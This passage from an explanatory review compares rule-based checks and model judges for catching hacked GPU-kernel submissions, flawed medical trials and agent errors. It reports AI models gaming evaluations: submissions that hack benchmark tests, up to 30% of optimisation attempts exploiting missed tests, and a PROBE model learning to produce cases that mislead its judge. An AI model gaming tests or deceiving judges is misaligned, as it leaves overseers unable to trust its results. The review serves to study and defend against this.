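The system ran in three contests for AMD chips. Before it was introduced, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. At the old rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacked.

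This is among the best evidence that a rule-based layer can work in live use, but it compares two periods, so a change in the entrants or the stage of the contests could explain part of the fall. Some entrants may also have found tricks that KernelGuard missed. Anyone can install KernelGuard and test a program before submitting it, which helps honest entrants avoid false alarms and cheats avoid detection. The package has a stricter setting for manual review, and its developers can compare old and new versions of the rules on cases that people have already judged.

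A hardware bound can also inform a model judge instead of triggering a rejection. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), the judge receives the speed-of-light calculation along with the code. A separate rule flags any program that runs only standard library functions, since the task was to write new ones.

### Screening trials and journal submissions

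Medical reviewers use a similar sequence to keep unreliable trials out of systematic reviews, which combine the results of all suitable studies on a question. Early screening matters because later corrections rarely reach the reviews. Mo and colleagues cite a study that found 1,330 retracted trials in 847 systematic reviews. Removing the trials changed whether the result was significant in 16% of the affected analyses. Other research found that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

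The clearest result comes from a Cochrane systematic review of ivermectin for COVID-19. The reviewers checked each trial's retraction status, registration, ethics approval, author group, reporting and the plausibility of its results. In the first update, they excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which changed the review's conclusions. The remaining trials showed no clear effect on deaths.

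Most of those checks required lookups or judgement, so the 40% doesn't measure what arithmetic checks can catch. A missing registration also doesn't prove that anyone invented the data.

Cochrane has backed INSPECT-SR, a list of 21 checks that reviewers apply before they extract data from a trial. Mo and colleagues propose a fuller sequence of checks. Programs would first look for retractions, duplicate publications, and anomalies in text, images or statistics. Reviewers would then compare each trial with its registered plan and apply INSPECT-SR mainly to the trials that raised concerns. People would make the final decision on every trial.

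They propose running GRIM and statcheck in the first stage but also recommend that reviewers reserve statistical forensics for trials that still raise concerns. A program can run simple arithmetic tests on every trial once it has the numbers. Examining patient-level data takes much longer, so it makes more sense as a late stage.

Journals can ask for those data before publication. In the *Anaesthesia* audit, the editors judged that 26% of the submitted trials contained fabricated data, a narrower category than false data. Publishers also use programs to find copied images and machine-written nonsense, but Mo and colleagues know of no widely adopted system that combines all these tests. They want any such system to prioritize trials for human review, because a false alarm could delay a sound trial and damage its authors' reputations.

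### Rules or model judges

Researchers disagree about how much of the checking to give to rules rather than model judges. Those who favour rules point out that a program gives the same verdict every time and that a reviewer can trace each rejection to a particular rule. Polat and colleagues object that a model judge may confabulate in the same way as the model it checks. Those who favour judges argue that rules cover only what someone has managed to express in code.

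Several groups have compared programmatic checks with language-model judges on the same material. *OpenComputer* measured both against people's verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compared judges based on Claude Haiku with Vouch, a program that decides whether to release answers from simulators written by language models. Each released the same number of answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites results for both methods on a set of mathematics problems.

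| Measure | Rules or program | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on 120 desktop tasks (*OpenComputer*) | 113 | 95 |
| Wrong simulator answers released (*Reproducing History Is Not Enough*) | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Wrong mathematics answers accepted (Gupta and Joshi) | 0% | 33.6% |
| Correct mathematics answers rejected (Gupta and Joshi) | 10.4% | 16.2% |

The mathematics checkers looked up the correct answers in an answer key. Their results still show a typical weakness of rules, which may reject "0.5" because the key lists "1/2". Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. Both patterns have exceptions, such as software tests that accept faulty programs.

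In *PROBE* (2026), the judge flagged too many violations. A model learned to find situations in which AI agents break their policies, for instance by changing data without asking for confirmation. The judge reported violations in 159 of 207 cases, but people found only 42, and 121 of the judge's flags were false. During training, the judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302. A fixed rule confirmed none of them, which suggests that the model had learned to produce cases that misled the judge.

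These comparisons favour rules partly because researchers chose questions that can be answered with rules. *OpenComputer* excluded 17 tasks that needed visual judgement, for example to tell whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), rules matched or beat a model judge at finding planted errors in explanations of software vulnerabilities, but this result applies to the stages that the designers could turn into rules.

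Judges can find cheating that existing tests miss. Shetty and Jain (2025) run a benchmark in which models try to make real software faster. Using a model-based detector, they found that up to 30% of a model's attempts exploited the benchmark in ways the correctness tests had missed. For chemical claims, Polat and colleagues found that a judge was precise where their program had trouble extracting the values.

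The choice can therefore differ between requirements within one system. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of agents that browse the web, uses rules to check nearly all its goals and a model judge for two subjective ones. The rules and the judge agreed on 99.87% of verdicts, so using rules on these clear-cut tasks changed almost no verdicts and was cheaper.

Using several judges may help with the subjective requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average. Some judges accepted partial evidence, while others added extra requirements. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. A developer should therefore measure how much the judges' errors overlap on the task before paying for more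 judges.
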